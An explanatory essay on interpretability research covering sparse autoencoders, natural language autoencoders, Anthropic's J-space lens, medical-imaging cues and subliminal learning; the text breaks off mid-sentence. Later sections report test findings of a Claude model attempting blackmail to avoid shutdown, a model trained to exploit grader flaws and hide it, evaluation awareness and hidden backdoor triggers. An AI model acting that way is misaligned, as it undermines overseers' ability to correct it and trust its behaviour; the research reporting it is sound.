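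Something that fits the dictionary poorly may still be expressible in words. A sparse autoencoder can only describe a vector as a sum of separate directions, and a model may organise information differently. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, ten features each covered only part of the curve that represents character count, but "the number of characters since the last line break" describes the whole curve.

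### Different dictionaries for the same model

Larger dictionaries often divide a concept that smaller ones treat as a single feature. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for punctuation that splits into features for question marks, full stops and commas. The paper also cites earlier work in which researchers doubled the size of a dictionary and found that only a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts.

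Feature splitting makes the share of named features hard to interpret. Suppose a dictionary has two features, one for punctuation and one that nobody can explain, so half its features have names. If the punctuation feature splits into three named features, the share rises to three quarters, though nobody has learned anything new about the model. At the extreme, a dictionary could hold a separate feature for every vector in the data. Anyone could then label each feature by quoting the text it came from, without explaining anything.

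Features can also merge. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that some features in larger dictionaries combined several from smaller ones. The toy dictionary shows how the sparsity penalty can cause this. Rebuilding a red, round thing exactly takes two strengths of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The sum of the two arrows also has length 1, so a fourth arrow for "red and round" could rebuild it with a single strength of 1, for a penalty of only λ. Training therefore favors the extra feature even if the model represents only the original three.

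The penalty can also leave gaps in a feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that is not active on the word "short", because a more specific feature has absorbed that case. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are at right angles, each with strength 1. Using both incurs a penalty of 2λ, while using a single direction along the diagonal between them requires a strength of √2 and incurs a penalty of only about 1.41λ. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), measured absorption rates average up to about 0.35 in some dictionaries and rise as dictionaries get larger and sparser. Someone who saw only the gaps might think the model had a strange concept of S words, even though the autoencoder caused them.

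Training the same autoencoder twice can also give different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of what the model uses. The problem also appears in networks that solve physics equations. In *PhysSAE* (2026), features from different runs had an average similarity of only about 0.35, even when paired as well as possible.

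More recent work suggests that the differences matter less than one would expect from the 30 per cent figure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the features that reappear across runs are mostly responsible for rebuilding vectors and preserving the model's predictions. The features that change have little effect individually, and many respond to rare surface details of the text. Together, however, they occupy regions of activation space that reappear across runs. Similarly, two surveyors would record different coordinates for the same field if one measured north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

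An unnamed feature can therefore be an artefact of the autoencoder. This is likely if the feature disappears in the next training run and removing it hardly changes the model's output. If it reappears and affects the output, it may represent something real but unfamiliar, as the circles in the modular addition network did before researchers worked out what they were for. But an inexpressible feature could do the same, and researchers who hadn't found a description for it couldn't tell it apart from an unfamiliar one. A low share of named features is thus weak evidence that any features are inexpressible.

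### Is a network a list of nameable concepts?

Labeling every feature makes most sense if a network is a collection of separate concepts. Lewis Smith, who himself works on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, argues against this picture in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He says it assumes that a network represents all or nearly all its features as directions in activation space, and that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both assumptions were true, a large enough dictionary with good labels would describe the whole network. Smith accepts that many features are directions, but he thinks researchers have too little evidence to conclude that nearly all of them are.

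Smith's simplest counterexample is a counter that tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. The counter has a definite function, but it need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Someone looking only at the text that activates such a feature would probably fail to label it. Smith also found features in small language models that helped track whether a noun was singular or plural, although the passages that most strongly activated them suggested something more specific.

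This is a strong objection to labelling features one at a time, but a much weaker one to describing them at all. Anyone who understood the program could accurately describe the counter as "the number of repetitions so far".

Smith's second objection is that a model's knowledge may not be represented in any one part of it. A chess program may choose a strong move by searching many possible continuations, without any internal state that contains the reasons for the choice. A dictionary of features would then have no entry to label, and an explanation would have to describe the search itself.

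In a comment on the essay, one reader pointed out that existing techniques probably cannot distinguish a network whose features are not all directions from one whose features are directions that people cannot understand. Smith agreed that these are separate possibilities. He added that strong versions of the hypothesis seem to predict that a large enough dictionary will settle on one true set of features, and that he knew of no evidence of this even in toy models. The later finding that only 30 per cent of features reappear when the starting values change supports his doubt. However, stable regions underlie many of the differences, which suggests that the dictionaries are not arbitrary.

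The philosopher Tim Räz argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023) that a set of examples never fully determines which concept they have in common. This problem would remain even if every feature were a direction. Researchers may conclude that part of an image classifier detects aeroplanes when it actually responds to shiny tubes with horizontal bars. Automated labelling has the same problem, because many descriptions fit any 40 passages. Choosing from a fixed list of concepts is no safer, because the best match may still be wrong.

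Räz accepts that humans may be unable to understand some of what networks represent, but he focuses on concepts people can grasp. For these, he recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses, since agreement between them is better evidence than any one result. He also suggests testing the methods on artificial data in which researchers have labelled the intermediate concepts.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, defines a human concept as one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively. The set of human concepts therefore changes over time, and "smartphone" was not in it a century ago. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that the useful concepts people do not use far outnumber those they do. He has no count to support this, and a concept nobody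 uses today could become a human concept once somebody learned to explain it.

Freiesleben also sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or changing it must disrupt what the network does with the concept. He finds that single neurons and similar units in image classifiers often fail to meet these conditions. In one network, researchers had linked up to 37 units to the concept "airplane", but removing the units linked to a concept usually had only a small effect on the network's ability to recognise the relevant class. Sparse autoencoders look for directions across many neurons, so these results do not directly apply to the features they find. The second condition still applies to those features, but the usual label scores test only the first.

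Researchers who expect better tools to close the gap can point to some improvements. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder's single formula with a separate calculation of the best strengths for each vector, which addresses the kind of error in the red-and-round example. With this change, dictionaries from separate training runs agreed substantially more in both vision and language models. Engels and colleagues also think sparse autoencoders can be improved in ways other than making them bigger, perhaps by adding components that do not have to be sparse.

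More consistent dictionaries would remove some artefacts, but two runs could still produce the same feature without anyone understanding it. The protein study compared its most and least stable features and found no difference in how interpretable they were, but almost none of the features in either group were clearly interpretable. A broader sample did show a link between stability and interpretability, some of which came from features for individual amino acids, which were both stable and interpretable by construction.

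Another response is to stop requiring one label per feature. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take in activation vectors and a question in ordinary English, then answer in words. An answer can describe several features together, so each feature doesn't need a separate meaning.

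## How much of a model's internal state can be turned into sentences?

Activation oracles answer questions about an activation vector in English, but their answers are hard to check. They are trained on vectors from conversations where researchers already know the right answer to each question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several and found that rewording a question could move their scores by 10 per cent in either direction. The oracles also made things up. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one gave an explanation about memorable brand names. The training recipe was simple, which probably made both problems worse.

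A question can also suggest its own answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a model represents the user as a Russian speaker could say yes without using the vector. Even if all the answers were right, they wouldn't show how much of the information in the vector the questions had missed.

In a natural language autoencoder, one language model describes a vector in words without being asked questions about it, and another rebuilds the vector from the description alone. Comparing the rebuilt vector with the original measures how much of the original's information the description preserved.

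### Rebuilding a vector from its description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, built natural language autoencoders for three versions of Claude, using vectors from about two-thirds of the way through each model. The describing model is a copy of the model under study. It receives the vector in place of one of its input tokens and writes a description of under 500 tokens. The rebuilding model is a copy of the layers that produced the vector. It takes in the description and outputs a new vector. Training adjusts both models to make this quantity small:

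loss = average of (length of the difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one)²

The researchers compare this loss with the error they would get by ignoring the descriptions and always guessing the average vector:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ average of (distance between the original vector and the average vector)²

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.8 and the descriptions reduced it to 0.24, the fraction of variance explained would be 1 − 0.24 ÷ 0.8, or 0.7.

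The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs, they degenerated into garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. The describing model learned to write these summaries from the matching vectors, and the rebuilding model learned to produce the vectors from the summaries. After this training alone, the rebuilt vectors typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

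Then, in the main training, the describing model writes descriptions and becomes more likely to write the kind that lead to small errors. The final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8. Because the formula squares the distances, the typical error at those scores is still 45 to 63 per cent of the error from guessing the average.

The two models could have developed a private code that only looks like English. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the score substantially.

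### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

A description could help rebuild a vector without mentioning anything the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and descriptions of the vector at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description throughout, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt one vector from the original description and one from the edited one, and added the difference between them to the model's activation vector at the line break.

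When they made this change strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. Replacing the whole vector with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It did in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier work had located the planned rhyme. The description therefore captured something that affects the output, but the vector rebuilt from it was not always an adequate substitute for the original.

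Adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might simply make a model more likely to say "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the model's vector. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had a smaller effect. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the result did not seem to reproduce in the public version of the model.

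The descriptions also contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description claimed the text referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source the passage did not mention. Descriptions were more reliable about the theme of a passage than about names or quotations. A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

Some false details probably help to rebuild the vector. Deleting a true claim from a description generally increased the error more than deleting a false one, but false claims related to the passage helped more than unrelated ones. The rebuilding model can still infer roughly what kind of text it is from the name of the wrong Korean chronicle. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the fraction of variance explained rose, so a higher score does not mean a more truthful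 description. The researchers could check claims about the text, but had no comparable way to check claims about the model's plans or suspicions.

### Finding the words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic announced in July 2026, measures only how strongly an activation vector inclines a model to say each word in its vocabulary. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) describes what the lens revealed as a workspace for ideas that Claude holds without putting them into words. More exactly, the model is ready to put these ideas into words, whether or not it does.

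*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the lens by giving each token one direction, called a lens vector, at each layer. To find these directions, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the model's internal vector at one layer would change the scores the model gives every token, at that position and all later ones. They then average the results over 1,000 prompts.

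Suppose an activation vector has only two entries. In one prompt, raising the first entry by 1 raises the score for "spider" by 3, and raising the second by 1 raises the score by 1. In another prompt, the effects are 1 and −1. The effects average 2 and 0, so the lens vector for "spider" is (2, 0). The second entry affects the score in both prompts, but in opposite directions, so it does not indicate a general readiness to say "spider".

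Comparing an activation vector with all the lens vectors gives a ranked list of tokens. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, "21" came to the top of the list first, then "42" a few layers later, and finally the answer, "49". The model did not write out "21" or "42".

The J-space is the set of all vectors that can be made by adding together a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, each scaled by a non-negative amount. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing Anthropic's announcement, noted that several people had found this confusing and that at least one had mistaken the J-space for an ordinary subspace, like a flat sheet inside a room. The model has more tokens than dimensions, so the lens vectors together may reach every part of activation space. The limit on how many can be combined at once keeps the J-space small.

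### Seven per cent of a concept

To measure how much of a concept lies in the J-space, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompts of the form "Tell me about [concept]" and recorded the vector just before each answer. They subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, then used 16 lens vectors to reconstruct as much of the remainder as they could. This captured a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance.

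Some of that could come from having so many tokens to choose from. In a space with as many dimensions as Kimi K3's, the best 16 of 160,000 random directions would capture about 3 per cent of a typical vector.

But the small part that lies in the J-space has a large effect on what the model says. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before it answered, the researchers swapped the representation of its item, such as soccer, for that of another, such as rugby. Swapping only the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest, which carries about 93 per cent of the variance, did so in 5 per cent, even though both changes were scaled to the same size. When the researchers also stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, the 5 per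 cent fell to zero.

This contrast partly results from the method, because the researchers chose the lens vectors for their effect on the model's words. More surprisingly, the same directions also matter for unspoken steps in reasoning, such as working out which country a question is about before recalling its capital. Swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept changed the final answer in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the remaining part changed it in 28 per cent. The latter figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space part fixed.

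A median of about 25 lens vectors are active at once in the middle layers. Researchers counted them by adding lens vectors until another one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. This count does not mean that the model represents 25 separate ideas, because vectors for related words can be active together. After only the word "shark", the model's J-space already contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". When the model was given a list of unrelated words, only about six of the listed words were present at any point, and only one or two at any single layer.

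To find out what lies outside the J-space, the researchers compared the lens vectors with features from a sparse autoencoder. Few features pointed in directions similar to those of the lens vectors, and most of the others tracked syntax and other low-level information. This finding concerns features across the whole model, so it doesn't show that the other 93 per cent of the concept "rugby" is grammar. That remainder may contain facts about rugby that no short list of tokens expresses.

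### What outside researchers made of it

Anthropic published three invited responses with the paper, collected in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In it, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the finding a landmark. They helped develop the theory that inspired it, in which the brain makes a small part of its information available for speech and reasoning. But they suspect the count of 25 is too high, because several tokens may describe different aspects of one object or scene.

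Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness think the lens may also miss much. A concept such as "sheepdog" may have no lens vector because it is not a single token, while "dog", "DOG" and "chien" can each have one although they mean the same thing. The researchers find strong evidence that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form a single system, because directions chosen for their influence on later words might have that influence for many unrelated reasons.

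The third response is by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the first author of the modular addition study. It includes an independent replication of some of the findings on a model whose parameters anyone can download. Smaller efforts include *JLence*, a from-scratch version of the method that runs on a laptop with small Qwen and Gemma models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces one small example on an open model.

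The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical, arguing in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. The J-space paper takes no position on whether Claude experiences anything, and the figures for variance and report do not depend on the answer.

Two of Hoel's other points, summarised in axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, do bear on those figures. He says that an older and simpler method, the logit lens, already finds much of the same structure. The logit lens treats each intermediate vector as though it came from the last layer and converts it directly into token scores. Anthropic's researchers agree, but say the logit lens is less reliable, especially in earlier layers. The overlap makes the new method less original, but also means the result does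 not depend entirely on one way of calculating directions. Hoel also objects that the researchers chose the boundaries of the middle layers after seeing the data. They concede that their choice of where those layers end was "somewhat post-hoc".

### Why the two figures don't conflict

Two Anthropic results measure different aspects of what a model can express in words. A natural language autoencoder uses sentences to recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a model's internal state. The J-space part of a concept accounts for 6 to 7 per cent of the variance.

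| | Natural language autoencoder | J-space part of a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Vector to rebuild | activation vectors from ordinary text | concept vectors, after subtracting an average |
| Material | a description of under 500 tokens | 16 single tokens, each with a strength |
| How it becomes a vector | a trained network reads it | fixed directions are added together |
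| Variance recovered | 60–80% | 6–7% |

The lens recovered at most 10 percentage points more from ordinary activation vectors than from random directions, so the choice of vector probably explains little of the gap.

The more important difference is between a list of tokens and written text. Choosing 16 tokens from a vocabulary the size of Kimi K3's takes fewer than 300 bits, plus the bits needed to record each token's strength. A text of 500 tokens could hold up to about 8,600 bits, although ordinary prose uses much less. Sentences can also express relations. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related, while "a spider has eight legs" does.

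The trained network also adds a lot of information. If a description mentions a limerick about a rabbit, the rebuilding model can use what it has learned about how Claude represents limericks, including their rhythm, grammar and likely next words, even if the description mentions none of these. A sum of the fixed directions for "rabbit" and "poem" contains only those two directions.

Neither figure therefore measures the share of a model's internal state that can be put into words. A longer description, a better rebuilding model or a lens with directions for whole phrases could raise them even if the model under study stayed the same.

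### Variance is not meaning

The fraction of variance explained weights differences between vectors by their size, not their importance. Suppose one entry in a vector varies by about 10 units with the style of a text, and another varies by about 1 unit with whether the model classifies the text as a trick. The variances are about 100 and 1, so a description of the style would explain 99 per cent of their combined variance and leave out that classification.

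The J-space researchers changed a model's behaviour by removing a few directions from its internal state. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model usually identified the situation as artificial, and tokens such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space. When the researchers removed the directions for about 30 such tokens, the share of runs in which the model stated that it was being tested fell from 71 per cent to 3. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Most of the vector might still have been recoverable from a description that left out those directions.

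A natural language autoencoder's score therefore doesn't show whether the missing 20 to 40 per cent is unimportant or includes what matters most in a particular case. The score is also a poor guide to how useful the descriptions are. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 scored lower than those for the two Haiku models, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information the researchers expected to find.

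A high score also shows only that a network can rebuild the vector accurately from the description, and that network started as part of the model under study. If the describing model copied out the original text, the rebuilding model could run the text through its layers and recover nearly the same vector. The score would be close to 1, but a reader would have learned nothing about how the model had interpreted the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise this danger and found that some descriptions quote whole sentences from the text. Complete copying is impossible in their set-up because the texts are longer than the maximum description length. But nobody has shown that a person can get as much information from a description as the network does.

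### What the model can report and what an observer can describe

A model may be unable to report something that researchers can describe easily, such as the character count of a line. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in its J-space. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. They then replaced every number in the forties in the J-space with the matching number in the sixties. The answer changed to 65, but the same replacement did not move the line breaks when the model was only continuing the text.

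The model must therefore track the length of a line in a form that its J-space does not contain. Yet people can describe that form in detail, as the work on the six-dimensional curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed. The model also tracks the language of a passage outside the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model named French as the passage's language but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic, the J-space plays no part in most of what the model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts.

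An informal experiment in *Pranav Viswanath’s Shortform* tested the difference on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. It split vectors for concepts such as "secrecy", "elephant" and "democracy" into a J-space part and a remainder, added one or the other to the model's activations, and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The model reported the concept when given the J-space part but not when given the remainder. The remainder still affected the model's behaviour, and a natural language autoencoder could still describe the concept from it. The experiment appeared in a forum post without peer review. It is evidence that people can describe some things a model cannot report, but it reveals little about concepts that nobody has a word for, because the concepts it tested already have English names.

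Sometimes a model could report something but does not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in its grader and to conceal this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the grader gave such recipes higher scores. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder sometimes referred to the flaws as a known phenomenon, although the autoencoder's training text never mentioned them. A sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of flaws in the grader. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions of later layers mentioned particular flaws but not this general idea.

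The descriptions can also miss what a model states. In tests of whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated, the researchers described the vectors at 50 randomly chosen tokens in each transcript. These descriptions revealed suspicion in several tests where the model never stated any. In the blackmail test, however, the model stated its suspicion more often than the descriptions revealed it. Even the descriptions of vectors at tokens next to the statement did not mention the suspicion.

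Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information takes a form that no copy of the model can put into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to name the trigger even though other methods can detect it. Each description also covers only one vector, so it cannot explain the shape that many vectors form together or the steps the model takes to use them. Researchers can still work these out by experiment and describe them, as they did for line breaks.

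## Do models rely on patterns that people cannot see or describe?

Line length is a familiar idea, but networks that read medical images have picked up patterns that specialists did not know existed.

### A patient's sex from a photograph of the eye

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but they do not learn to tell men from women in these pictures. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained networks on data from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease. The networks could also predict sex, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. Given one man's photograph and one woman's, both picked at random, the network would give the man's the higher "male" score 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

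Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, highlighted the optic disc in 78 per cent of the samples and the blood vessels in 71 per cent. But a heat map only shows where the evidence is, not whether the network is responding to the size of the disc, its colour or something else about it.

Later networks did less well. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of 0.93, but their accuracy was only 78.6 per cent on photographs from an outside source. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) got an AUC of 0.80 in a mixed population of clinic patients. The signal is real, but its strength depends on the people photographed and probably on how the photographs were taken.

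Other researchers looked for cues that people could measure. Yamashita and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, combined measurements of colour, disc shape and artery position, and identified sex with 77.9 per cent accuracy. A later paper on schoolchildren, *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, summarises the differences that study found: women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities and a more oval disc, and one artery ran closer to the fovea. The 2020 study tested about 40 measurements on the same data without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The researchers also chose the measurements from clinical knowledge, and the network may rely on different ones.

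In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a network to identify sex from a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes. They then produced heat maps and altered photographs until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. From these images the researchers formed 14 specific hypotheses, such as "the area around the disc is darker in males". Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again on another 400 after a correction for multiple tests. Those five were that men's vessels had more junctions, more branches and a greater total length, that they covered more of one quarter of the retina, and that the area around the disc was darker in men.

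People can describe these differences, but they are too small to notice. The number of junctions, the clearest of the five, averaged 349 in men and 333 in women, but it typically varied by about 55 within each sex. If the counts follow bell curves, guessing that the eye with more junctions is the man's would be right only 58 per cent of the time. Combining all five cues perfectly would raise this to about 65 per cent if they were independent, but three of them measure the same branching. Reaching 97 per cent would take around 80 independent cues as strong as the junction count. A network can combine that many weak cues, but a person can't do it by looking at a photograph. The original network may therefore rely on ordinary cues that people could describe but not combine by eye, though nobody has listed them.

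Delavari and colleagues also tested whether people could learn the cues. They asked 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs to pick the male eye from each of 100 male-female pairs. Both groups scored about 52 per cent, no better than chance. After about 15 minutes of training, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9 per cent and the others 66.2. The network that inspired the training had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on its two test sets. An AUC also measures how often the network would choose correctly within such pairs, so the trained people performed close to its level. But that network was far weaker than Poplin's, and nobody has trained people to reach 97 per cent.

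The training combined a presentation of the cues with 50 practice pairs in which participants saw the right answer, and no group received only one of the two. *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* notes in its review of earlier work that people can learn visual features they find difficult to put into words, so some of the improvement may have come from the practice and not from the descriptions.

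*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still calls the specific features behind the network's predictions elusive. In a follow-up on patients with diabetic eye disease, the researchers matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and disease severity so that the network could not use those differences as a shortcut, according to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* (2026).

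### Recorded race from X-rays

A shortcut of this kind is harder to rule out in the case of *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), which showed that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images in which clinical experts could not see it. The published 2022 version, with Judy Gichoya as first author, reports AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays from outside sources, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

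The researchers tested several possible explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and disease distribution with 0.61. They also cropped the images and filtered out fine or coarse detail. The networks still did well, even on some images so degraded that people could not make out any anatomy. Their predictions did not seem to depend on any single body part or level of detail.

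How hospitals take and process chest X-rays may partly explain why models can recognize a patient's race from them. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), William Lotter found that a model's predictions shifted when he changed an image's contrast range or how much of the body it showed. If hospitals tend to X-ray some groups of patients with different equipment or from a different angle, a network could learn those differences instead of anything about the patients' bodies. People can name and measure such settings, but nobody has shown that they fully explain how models recognize race.

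This case supports the claim that experts have no description of the cue. It gives little reason to think that no description exists, because researchers have so far tested only the explanations they could think of, and one of those seems to be partly right.

### Images that mean one thing to a network and another to people

Laboratory experiments can isolate a pattern more cleanly than hospital data can. Researchers have known for over a decade that a change to an image too small for people to see can make a network label a dog as a frog. Ilyas, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the change contains information that helps predict the label, whereas many had seen the error as a malfunction.

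"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment with small colour photographs from ten categories. The researchers altered each photograph slightly so that a trained network assigned it to the next category on the list, then changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog was now labelled "frog", and every frog was labelled "horse". They trained a new network on only these photographs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the new network had learned from the visible shapes, it would have called ordinary dogs frogs and got almost everything wrong. Instead, it got about 44 per cent right, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. It must have learned faint patterns that occur both in the altered dog pictures and in ordinary pictures of frogs.

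Researchers call these patterns non-robust features because small changes to an image can remove or reverse them. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so anyone could print out exactly how the researchers altered it, but nobody would learn from the printout what makes the pattern frog-like.

People may have a better sense of how networks classify strange images than this suggests. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess how a machine would label images that had fooled networks, some of which looked like television static. People often had to choose between just two labels. Across eight experiments, they picked the machine's label more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers disputed the result in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They found that agreement was much weaker and more variable than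 reported, and that it depended on which images and alternative labels the researchers used. Even strong agreement would not count much against Ilyas and his co-authors, because choosing the likelier of two labels for a picture of static is easier than saying what the static has in common with the named object, and the changes in the frog experiment are too faint to see.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc, Mądry and McDermott looked for the opposite mismatch, images that a network treats as the same but people do not. The term "metamer" comes from the study of colour, where it refers to lights that look identical to people despite having different mixtures of wavelengths. To make a model metamer, they recorded the activation vector that a natural image produced at one layer, then adjusted a noise image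 until it produced nearly the same vector at that layer. Later layers then process both images in almost the same way.

People often couldn't recognise metamers made from late layers at all, including sounds made from hearing networks. Changes to training made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less often than the networks they were made from. When people couldn't recognise a metamer, other networks usually couldn't either. The authors conclude that each model ignores some differences particular to that model, in addition to those the task requires it to ignore.

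Metamers are therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge. An unrecognisable metamer of a dog shows that the layer has discarded information people need to recognise a dog, not that the network detects something about dogs that people have missed. At most, it supports the interpretation that people lack words for what the network represents, since no English word covers the set of images that one layer of one network responds to in the same way.

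### A love of cats in lists of numbers

Language models can pass on a trait through text that appears to have nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else. They then train a second copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of these answers. In some cases, the student then says "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

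A faint bias can hold a lot of information when there are many examples. Suppose that a model normally writes a certain number 10% of the time, and that the instruction to love cats raises this to 12%. No reader would notice the difference, but after 10,000 independent chances to write the number, the data would typically be about a billion times more likely with the instruction than without it.

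Researchers disagree about where such biases come from. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) consider whether they come from meaningful or accidental links. A model that loves cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, or "cat" might affect certain numbers only because of how the parameters happened to turn out. To test which is more likely, they added random noise to a model's parameters, then made both teacher and student from the noisy model. Noise should weaken meaningful links and create more accidental ones. Transfer from teacher to student became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. Hadley and Gultepe say this does not prove that noise is the only cause, but it fits earlier findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal and that transfer works best when teacher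 and student start from the same model.

To explain how a trait transfers from a teacher model to a student, Zur and colleagues proposed that a model cannot raise the probability of "owl" without also raising that of certain numbers, such as "087", because it has far fewer dimensions than tokens to score. Schrodi and colleagues replied that transfer does not require such entanglement. They traced most of the transfer to the small fraction of tokens on which a teacher with the trait and one without it would make different predictions.

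Nief and colleagues think the effect depends a lot on how researchers train the student. The usual method, LoRA, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called its rank. In one Qwen model, the share of answers naming a wolf started at 8.9 per cent, rose to 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and fell back to 22 per cent at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters, and largely disappeared when they removed the model's standard opening instruction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", before asking about animals.

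These results show that the student's learning is fragile, but the information in the numbers is not. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recovered the trait from the numbers even when the student had failed to pick it up. They look for the instruction that best predicts the teacher's answers, by making this quantity as small as possible:

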